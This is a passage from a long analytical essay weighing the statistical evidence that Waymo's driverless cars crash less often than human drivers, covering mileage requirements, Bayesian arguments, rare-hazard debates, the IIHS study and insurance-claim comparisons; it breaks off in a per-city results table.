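Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in its five main metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a total of 127 million at the end of September 2025, and its *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports more than 220 million at the end of March 2026. Waymo said in an earlier update that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet covers in under six weeks what Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover in a year.

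Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support strong claims about injury and airbag crashes, if its human benchmarks are sound. By its figures, average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, and its cars had about 180. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the numbers are about 437 and 80. These counts are large enough to estimate Waymo's injury-crash rate to within about 15% and its airbag-crash rate to within about 22%.

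Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone are much rarer. Waymo had about three, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of 14. But even 8.8 would be about 85% below the benchmark. The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

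Waymo's fleet has only just driven far enough for a record without deaths to be useful evidence of safety. At the 2013 human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet no safer than people would have a 5.2% chance of having none. The cars probably passed the RAND figure of 275 million miles in early July 2026. That figure applies only if nobody died in any crash involving the cars, including crashes that another driver caused, because the human rate counts those deaths too. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

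A clean record in one city can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 0.22 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of matching Waymo's record. By the 3/*p* rule, Waymo would need nearly 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate.

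Waymo now has much of the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought was out of reach. But it collected that evidence by driving members of the public, so their conclusion about proving safety before release still stands.

### What the formula assumes

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in every mile, which requires that the software and the mix of roads, weather and traffic do not change. Zhao and colleagues call this model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. They also suggest that the rate might stay roughly constant while the driving software changes, because a simpler safety system could catch most of the software's mistakes.

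The rule also requires each mile to be independent of every other, which is doubtful for a fleet. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are neither random nor independent. A storm can put hundreds of cars with the same software on flooded streets within an hour, and if one car mishandles the water, the others probably will too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many vehicles fail together.

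Common-cause failures, in which one fault affects several cars, make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose failures always come in batches of *m* cars. For the same average failure rate *p*, batches are *m* times rarer than single failures would be, so the chance of a clean record over *n* miles rises to exp(−*pn*/*m*) and the distance needed rises to 3*m*/*p*. With batches of five, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to almost 1.4 billion.

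### What a software release does to the record

Philip Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post about the RAND calculation, he wrote that every software update or change in the operating environment "potentially invalidates previous experience".

On the strictest reading, only the miles since the latest release count. If each release lasted a week and covered 4 million miles, a week without a death would show only that the death rate was below 75 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate.

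A week of driving is more useful for detecting common failures. Waymo's cars currently have about three injury crashes in a week's 4 million miles, while its benchmark for human drivers implies 15. A software release that crashed as often as the human benchmark would therefore stand out within a week. A release that doubled Waymo's injury crash rate would average five or six a week. The old software would have five or more in about one week in seven by chance, so a week of injury crashes alone would not be enough to detect the deterioration reliably.

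Waymo's published comparisons instead pool the miles from all its releases. The company argues that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It also says recent driving dominates the total, and more than half of the miles do date from after September 2025. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the cars have affected road safety so far. But it can hide a dangerous release, because one that tripled the crash rate for a week would raise the average over 271 million miles by only about 3%.

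To decide whether a new release is safe enough, Waymo says it tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and relies on its safety case. It does not use the pooled record for this. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it had begun driving its latest system in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board, so it evidently did not consider its mileage in other cars sufficient proof of safety.

### Combining prior evidence with clean miles

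If an update leaves most of the software unchanged, miles driven before it are still evidence about the failure rate, but they should not count in full. Bayesian statistics can give them partial weight. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates based on evidence from before the test, and uses the test results to revise those probabilities.

The usual difficulty is that nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might be 90% confident that a car meets its design target but not know how to distribute the other 10% over the worse possibilities. With few or no failures in the data, an arbitrary choice about that 10% can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this choice. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the lowest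 final confidence in the car.

In the main example, the design target is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, and the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets it. The assessor needs to show only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If no deaths occur in testing, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target rate and the other 10% just above the human rate.

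The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, a rise by a factor of 19/9, or 2.1. If *p* is the human death rate and *ε* the target rate, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by exp((*p* − *ε*)*n*), so the rise takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. With a prior confidence of 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure.

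Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed. Zhao and colleagues imagine it coming from a relatively simple safety system, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Waymo (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous ones. This resembles the system Zhao and colleagues imagine, but Waymo calls the layer AI-based, so conventional verification may not apply. Starting with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people is a demanding assumption, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify sufficiently strong priors still "requires investigation".

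After one death, the method also requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new software version or a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a failure in City A, and the company wants to move it to City B. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous in City B, all 69 million miles count there and it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car must drive another 19 million failure-free miles in City B, or about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

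City B needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million that were enough in City A, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the car met its design target in City A but believes only that it will probably be no worse in City B. More driving in City A cannot remove the doubt about whether the two cities are alike. The same figures apply when comparing an old and a new version of the software instead of two cities.

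### An invented example with flooded roads

The following example is invented, but flooded roads have led to a real recall. Suppose a car fails once per 10 million miles in ordinary driving. One mile in a million is on a flooded high-speed road, and the car fails once in every 10 of those miles. Flooding then also causes one failure per 10 million miles overall, so the total failure rate is one per 5 million miles.

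Over 5 million miles, the fleet drives about five flooded miles and has an average of 0.5 flood failures. The chance of seeing none is exp(−0.5), or 61%, so a company with a record of this length would probably have no sign that its cars can't handle floods. It would need 30 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood failure.

Now the company takes the same cars and software to a city with 20 times as much flooding. Flood failures rise from one to 20 per 10 million miles while ordinary failures stay at one, so the total rises from two to 21, or 10.5 times as many. Over another 5 million miles, the cars would have about 10 flood failures.

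The company could not have used the 3/*p* rule to predict the higher failure rate in the second city. Five million miles without a failure in the first city support a rate of at most one failure per 1.7 million miles. That limit was correct for the first city, where the true rate was one per 5 million miles. In the second city the true rate is one per 476,000 miles, about 3.5 times the limit.

Miles on flooded roads would be far more informative. Thirty of them without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails no more than once per 10 flooded miles. If the company thought to test for flooding, it could drive those 30 miles on a test track in an afternoon, whereas its ordinary service would have to cover about 30 million miles to encounter them.

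Waymo's record is similarly uninformative about snow, because by its account none of the cities in its comparison gets an appreciable amount.

### Koopman's argument about rare hazards

The flood example has a single rare hazard, which the company could fix after finding it. Koopman argues that real roads may have so many rare hazards that fixing them one at a time barely reduces the total risk.

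Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about 10 times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

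If a kind of surprise occurs at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of not encountering it in *N* miles of testing is exp(−*λN*). If each kind is fixed perfectly after it first occurs, the remaining risk is the sum of *λ* × exp(−*λN*) over all kinds. The exponential is exp(−10) for the first car, so testing removes more than 99.99% of the risk, but it is exp(−0.01) for the second, so 99% of the risk remains. Both cars had the same failure rate at the start, so their early records would have looked alike.

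Statisticians call a distribution like the second car's heavy-tailed, because the rare events in its tail account for a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman writes that such a distribution could prevent a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working. His slides mark the real-world heavy tail with a question mark, and his numbers are hypothetical, showing what would happen if the tail were that heavy.

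Koopman has since given reasons to expect one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that familiar things can combine to create a hazard. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on. But if the person is a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". The right response depends on the combination of person, pole and sign, and ordinary things combine in enormous numbers of ways. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, argues more generally that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one leaves the others in place.

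Koopman adds that retraining does not always correct the fault it was meant to fix. Passing the test that revealed a fault does not prove that the fault is gone. Koopman and colleagues cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, which holds that debugging a program until it passes its tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

He thinks companies need to find enough hazards, though not all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He expects this to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Until then, he thinks remote assistance is necessary, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

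### The reply from large fleets

Developers reply that a large fleet encounters rare hazards quickly and that every car benefits from what one car encounters. Waymo (2023) wrote that its system can learn from events across the entire fleet, whereas a human driver learns mostly from personal experience. In 2026 it said that its cars deal with "one in a million events" every week. If a hazard occurs once per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about four times a week.

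A company can also find problems in its software before they cause a crash. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that search driving logs for problematic situations and use them to improve the software. Simulation can then produce many variations of one encounter. Koopman, Kane and Black consider a similar approach possible in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, in which a company watches for unusual situations and fixes the problems behind near misses before a similar event causes harm. They add that the company would have to deal with the chance that one rare event affects many cars at once.

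The benefit of a larger fleet depends on how rare each hazard is. At Waymo's pace, a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles turns up about every 25 weeks. One that occurs once per 100 billion miles turns up about every 480 years, and even a fleet 10 times as large would encounter it only about every 48 years. Large fleets therefore solve the problem of Koopman's first car, but they barely help with his second unless one fix covers many hazards.

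One fix might well cover many rare situations. Software that learns to treat standing water cautiously may handle thousands of different flooded streets, which would then count as a single hazard. Koopman himself expects that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

A larger fleet also encounters more hazards in public. Squair (2018), in the mailing-list post *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, took from Koopman's argument that a tenfold increase in vehicles would make all the very rare events visible. This can happen even if the failure rate per mile stays the same. Residents and regulators experience the number of failures, which grows with the fleet until fixes lower the rate enough to offset the added miles.

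Waymo also argues that its crash rates would not be so far below human ones if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people meet. This argument is good for places where Waymo already drives. The crash rate there includes harm from every hazard the fleet encountered, even those nobody anticipated, so any serious crashes from a heavy tail of rare hazards are already in the total. Koopman's calculation is about how fast fixing problems lowers a rate, and a slow decline is tolerable if the rate is already acceptable. Waymo's argument is much weaker for a new city, where hazards that were rare in the old record may be common.

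Counting new kinds of failure would help decide between Koopman's view and the developers'. Over a distance like Waymo's 271 million miles, the number of new kinds of failure per million miles should have fallen by about 93% if hazards are like those of Koopman's first car, but by only 0.3% if they are like those of the second. The overall crash rate can't replace this count, because it also falls when engineers fix common faults. Each city would need a separate count, because new streets bring new hazards.

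The difficult part is deciding whether two failures are of the same kind. A practical test would be to rerun the second failure in simulation with the fix for the first one installed. If the car still fails, the fix did not generalise. Waymo has the logs and simulator to do this, but outsiders do not, and companies can keep the relevant details of their crash reports confidential.

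## Crash and insurance comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's mileage can support claims such as 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but these claims depend on the human benchmarks used. A benchmark is hard to construct because robotaxi companies report many trivial contacts, while people don't report about half of their crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. One reason people don't report minor collisions, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), is that they don't want their insurance premiums to rise.

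The mismatch between Waymo's incident reports and police-reported crashes is large enough to reverse the result. In *Rise of the machines*, the full paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. These rates would suggest that Waymo crashed 83% more often than people. After matching the two kinds of record, Teoh and colleagues concluded that Waymo crashed 68% less often.

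### Ways to match the records

One remedy is to raise the human crash count to account for unreported crashes. If a share *u* of crashes is unreported, multiplying the reported count by 1/(1 − *u*) gives the total. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies its human injury benchmark by about 1.47. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction for crashes that only damage property is much larger and less certain. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying by 2.5 or 3.3. Teoh and colleagues add that this method assumes unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that companies do report.

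Researchers can avoid most of the correction by counting only severe outcomes, such as a deployed airbag or a serious injury, which both sides usually report, but this leaves a much smaller sample. The outcome must also mean the same thing for both kinds of vehicle. A tow does not, because companies send a truck for any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor. Jang (2026) recoded the federal reports for the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found 791 crashes in which a truck towed only the automated car and 159 in which it towed the other vehicle. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since most of the automated cars were standing still when someone hit them. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes look 10 times as common among robotaxi crashes as among human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other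 vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

A researcher can also read the company's description of each incident and judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. This keeps more crashes than a severity filter, but it relies on judgement and what the company chose to write. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, because anyone who suffers damage has a financial reason to report it whether a human or a computer was driving.

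The rates must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts only its own crashed vehicles. If a robotaxi and a private car collide, the fleet's rate counts one crash against the fleet's miles alone, whereas the human crash rate counts one crash against the miles of both drivers. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 therefore makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

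Location matters too, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its miles driven there. The resulting benchmark shows how often average drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo drives. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

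### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records included duplicates because companies often filed updates and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash, as General Motors and Cruise did for Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't real crashes, such as a parking-lot gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

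Three researchers judged whether each of 736 crashes was police-reportable, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. A complaint of pain usually did not if the person then left the scene. At least two researchers had to agree on a rating, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They rated 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as not reportable. They kept the 159 crashes (22%) rated reportable or possibly reportable.

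Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with the human rate of 4.06. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49. Its overall crash rate by city ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to about equal to it in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

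The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the researchers' judgement, which matter more here than chance. They were sure about only 25 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted as reportable, and rated the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would put Waymo 88% below human drivers. Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of its 372 incidents were reportable, which would mean the researchers had missed most of them.

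Teoh and colleagues probably did miss some reportable crashes. As a check, they looked at how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the "not reportable" group. They took this as a sign that their method was conservative, but the "not reportable" group was so large that its 16% comes to about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that passed the filter. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, their crash rate would be about 60% below the human one. This estimate is fairly pessimistic, because police may turn up more readily when a crash involves a robotaxi.

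Jang got a similar result by using a large language model to apply written rules to the crash descriptions. The model classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would leave its crash rate 61% below the human rate. Jang also found that many descriptions left out important facts. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the model classified the crash as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided that mistake by checking the separate airbag entry in the federal data, but they also had to rely on the descriptions to judge the extent of the damage.

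Another weakness of the pooled human rate is that it weights each city by human mileage rather than Waymo's. The San Francisco area, where the human crash rate was lowest, accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage makes little difference, lowering the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The types of crash also fit the conclusion that the cars drive more carefully than people. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the second estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. Crashes with cyclists showed no improvement. Waymo had three reportable ones, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to almost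 four times as high.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers published a comparison over 56.7 million driverless miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They used severe outcomes and adjusted human injury counts instead of judging each crash description. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues took their Waymo mileage from this paper. Because the two studies cover nearly the same driving, their agreement is evidence that the result does not depend on how Waymo matched the records, but it does not show that the cars performed equally well in a separate test.

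Waymo's latest figures, to June 2026, cover almost five times as many miles. They show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected from human drivers (seven instead of 93) and 86% fewer with cyclists (nine instead of 65). The cyclist figure makes the IIHS result look more likely to be due to chance, although that figure covers only crashes with injuries.

The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark, and they made up about half of all its injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections, compared with 404 expected. One would expect this pattern from a car that rarely makes mistakes at intersections but cannot stop other drivers from hitting it.

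Waymo and IIHS report almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but Waymo's underlying rates, 0.67 per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, are each about two and a half times the IIHS figures. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas IIHS left out crashes that it thought nobody would have reported. Waymo also adds unreported crashes to the human rate and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive. The two comparisons cover different periods and cities as well. Comparing the robotaxi rate from one source with the human rate from the other would give a badly wrong answer, since Waymo's 0.67 is only 55% below the IIHS human rate.

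### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two comparisons of liability claims, which are claims by other people against the driver or the driver's insurer. They adjusted the human benchmark to the zip codes where Waymo's cars drove. In the first study (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. In the second, over about 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reduction in injury claims went from 100% to 92% as the mileage grew, which shows that a short record can exaggerate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

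The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

A liability claim depends partly on who was responsible, so these studies come closer to measuring the robotaxi's own mistakes than a count of all its crashes does. They also avoid the problem of crashes that people hide from the police. But a company might pay for a dented door without an insurance claim, and injury claims can take years to settle. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, as they can with public crash reports.

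### Who supplied the data

The next table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Driverless miles | Main results | Who did the work | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS, which also paid for it | State police records and federal mileage estimates |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes | Waymo | State police records and mileage data |
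| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo | State police records and mileage data |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, second study | 25 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Swiss Re with Waymo | Insurance claims |

Waymo supplied the robotaxi mileage for all four comparisons and wrote the crash reports used in the first three. No national regulator checks the mileage, but false mileage alone could explain the IIHS result only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles and claimed 50 million. An exaggeration that large would be difficult to hide because Waymo also reports mileage to California regulators.

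The IIHS study is the most independent of the four, because the institute has its own funding and made its own judgements about the crashes. It still has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist of good practice for such studies with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's safety page lists the institute's chief research officer among its "Safety Research Partners". Insurers have reason to want accurate crash rates, whether those rates are high or low. The paper is a preprint that has gone to a journal, but independent reviewers have not yet approved it.

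Rear-end crashes allow a comparison that doesn't require mileage. Each rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a whole strike as often as they are struck. In Jang's data on the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were struck. The IIHS counts for Waymo, two striking and 13 struck, give a similar ratio of 0.15. Without Waymo, Jang's ratio was 0.14, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be as high as 0.45. The method assumes that a car gets hit from behind in proportion to how much it drives. If robotaxis get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are.

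### Empty cars, impaired drivers and missing freeways

Critics have objected that many robotaxis carry nobody who could get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Only six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an outcome of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers on board. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, Waymo's injury-crash rate would have been about 40% higher but still 74% below the human rate. Jang attributed to empty cars about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes with an injury. Empty cars therefore help explain why robotaxi crashes are less severe, but they explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

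Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats do not produce most of the benefit. An empty car that hurts nobody also improves public safety, unless robotaxis add to traffic. Waymo estimates that crashes would rise overall only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, but that figure seems wrong. If robotaxi trips replace human-driven ones, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replace to cancel an 82% reduction. Any crashes on trips that people would not otherwise have made are additional.

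Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS result but considered the human driver too low a standard, because the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers and many people would expect a robotaxi to do better. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than people does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the average driver as a legitimate comparison because it shows how people drive. Waymo adds that nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone.

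Excluding impaired drivers would bring the human crash rate down to Waymo's only if those drivers caused at least 68% of police-reported crashes, even if they drove almost no miles. Drunk drivers alone are very unlikely to account for that many. A careful, sober driver must have a lower crash rate than the average, so Waymo's advantage over that driver is smaller than 68%, but none of these studies measures that advantage.

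None of the comparisons covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study period, and Teoh and colleagues made the comparison fairer by removing freeway mileage and crashes from the human data. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes had happened on freeways. On the remaining roads, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones, and no Waymo crashes happened where it was above 45. Some of the difference in injuries may therefore come from slower roads, but nobody has the mileage for each speed limit needed to work out how much.

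The studies also provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study period, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1. Waymo says it has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes in advance and will use it once the fleet has driven far enough. Setting the benchmark in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison later.

### Estimates that robotaxis are worse

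Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who joined NHTSA after warning about Tesla's driver-assistance system (London Reconnections), has published estimates in which robotaxis crash more often than human drivers. Waymo does not name her on its safety page, but it responds to such estimates there by citing differences in crash reporting and confusion between the number of crashes and the number of crashed vehicles.

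Those two mistakes can make Waymo's crash rate look about four times the national rate. Waymo's 372 unfiltered incidents come to 7.4 per million miles, compared with 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally. For the same cars and the same driving, using the correct unit and applying a reporting filter changes the result from four times as many crashes to two-thirds fewer. An estimate that robotaxis are worse than human drivers deserves attention only if it avoids both mistakes.

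Professional drivers are a better benchmark for robotaxis because they do the same job on similar streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco, using mileage data that the California Public Utilities Commission collects. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's had a significantly higher one in both its pilot and its later commercial service.

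This comparison also ranked the two companies in the opposite order from California's 2022 disengagement reports. It appeared after Cruise had lost its permits, so it did not predict that loss, but regulators already had much of the mileage and crash data it used. The IIHS study is consistent with this ranking. After filtering, 35% of Cruise's reported incidents were serious enough to keep, compared with 18% of Waymo's. However, Teoh and colleagues did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

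A more recent report, from Hunter College's transport research programme and the advocacy group Open Plans, claims that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. It also finds that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, replies that the claim about serious crashes is based on three crashes. In one of them, a speeding Tesla ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo.

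Removing that crash would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1, but removing it would be fair only if the ride-hail drivers' record also left out crashes that others caused. A stronger objection is that three crashes are too few for a reliable estimate, since the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo's driverless record also comes from other cities, with different streets and traffic from New York's. The report's call for a comparison with professional drivers is reasonable, but its figure doesn't establish which of the two would be safer in New York.

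Gizmodo cited a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) in which automated cars had 5.25 times the human accident rate at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times the rate in turns. Jang notes that the study included cars with driver-assistance systems as well as fully automated ones. It compared 2,100 accidents involving these cars with 35,113 involving human-driven cars, and had no mileage data. If robotaxis drive more at dusk than ordinary cars do, a larger share of their accidents will happen then, even if they are no worse at driving in low light. Jang's own data, which cover only driverless cars, include fewer crashes than expected where one vehicle turns across another's path. The dawn and dusk result is a good reason to collect mileage by time of day, but it does not establish that robotaxis are worse than human drivers in low light.

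### How far the results reach

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concluded that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* put Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers. The two claims are compatible because the first is about the whole industry and the second is only about Waymo.

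There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the cities where they had driven most. None of the objections comes close to accounting for the difference. A fair estimate of the reduction is 60% to 70% for police-reportable crashes, and it is probably 70% to 80% or more for injury crashes.

The early record also predicted the later one well. Waymo's first comparison of this kind, in October 2023, covered 7.1 million miles and showed 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 38 times as far, with newer software and in more places, and the reduction was 82%. Waymo changed its benchmark in between, so the match is less exact than it looks. Still, the 2023 figure was a roughly accurate forecast of Waymo's average performance, and a better one than the disengagement reports ever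 provided.

But most of those later miles came from the same few metropolitan areas. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings "may not apply to future locations where Waymo deploys", or to other companies' driverless cars. They want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised cars. They also think reading descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

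### Danger without a collision

A crash rate counts only collisions. If a robotaxi runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear, the fleet adds a few miles without a crash, so its crash rate falls slightly. The same happens if a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or drives on the wrong side of an empty road.

The comparison also leaves out some collisions. If a robotaxi cuts in front of another car and that car swerves into a pole, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA because the robotaxi allegedly contributed. Waymo excludes such crashes from its published rates if nothing touched its car, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles and so omit human drivers in the same position. This makes the comparison fair, but both rates leave out the harm from these crashes.

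Suppose a software fault makes a fleet's cars perform a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times, with a one-in-5,000 chance of hitting someone each time. There is an 82% chance that the cars would hit nobody, in which case the fault would not affect the crash rate. If one car did hit someone, Waymo's total of about 180 injury crashes would rise by only 0.6%.

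## Crash rates in each new city

Waymo's public driverless service started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and a small Austin operation started in 2024, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. Each launch was a rough natural experiment, because Waymo took similar technology to streets that its earlier record did not cover. A forecaster could have assumed that the cars would crash as often per mile as in earlier cities, or that their crash rate would stay the same percentage below the local human rate. These forecasts differ whenever human crash rates differ between cities.

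### The first four cities

Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction for 2021 to 2024, which the table breaks down by city. It gives rates per million miles for crashes they rated as reportable or possibly reportable to the police.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
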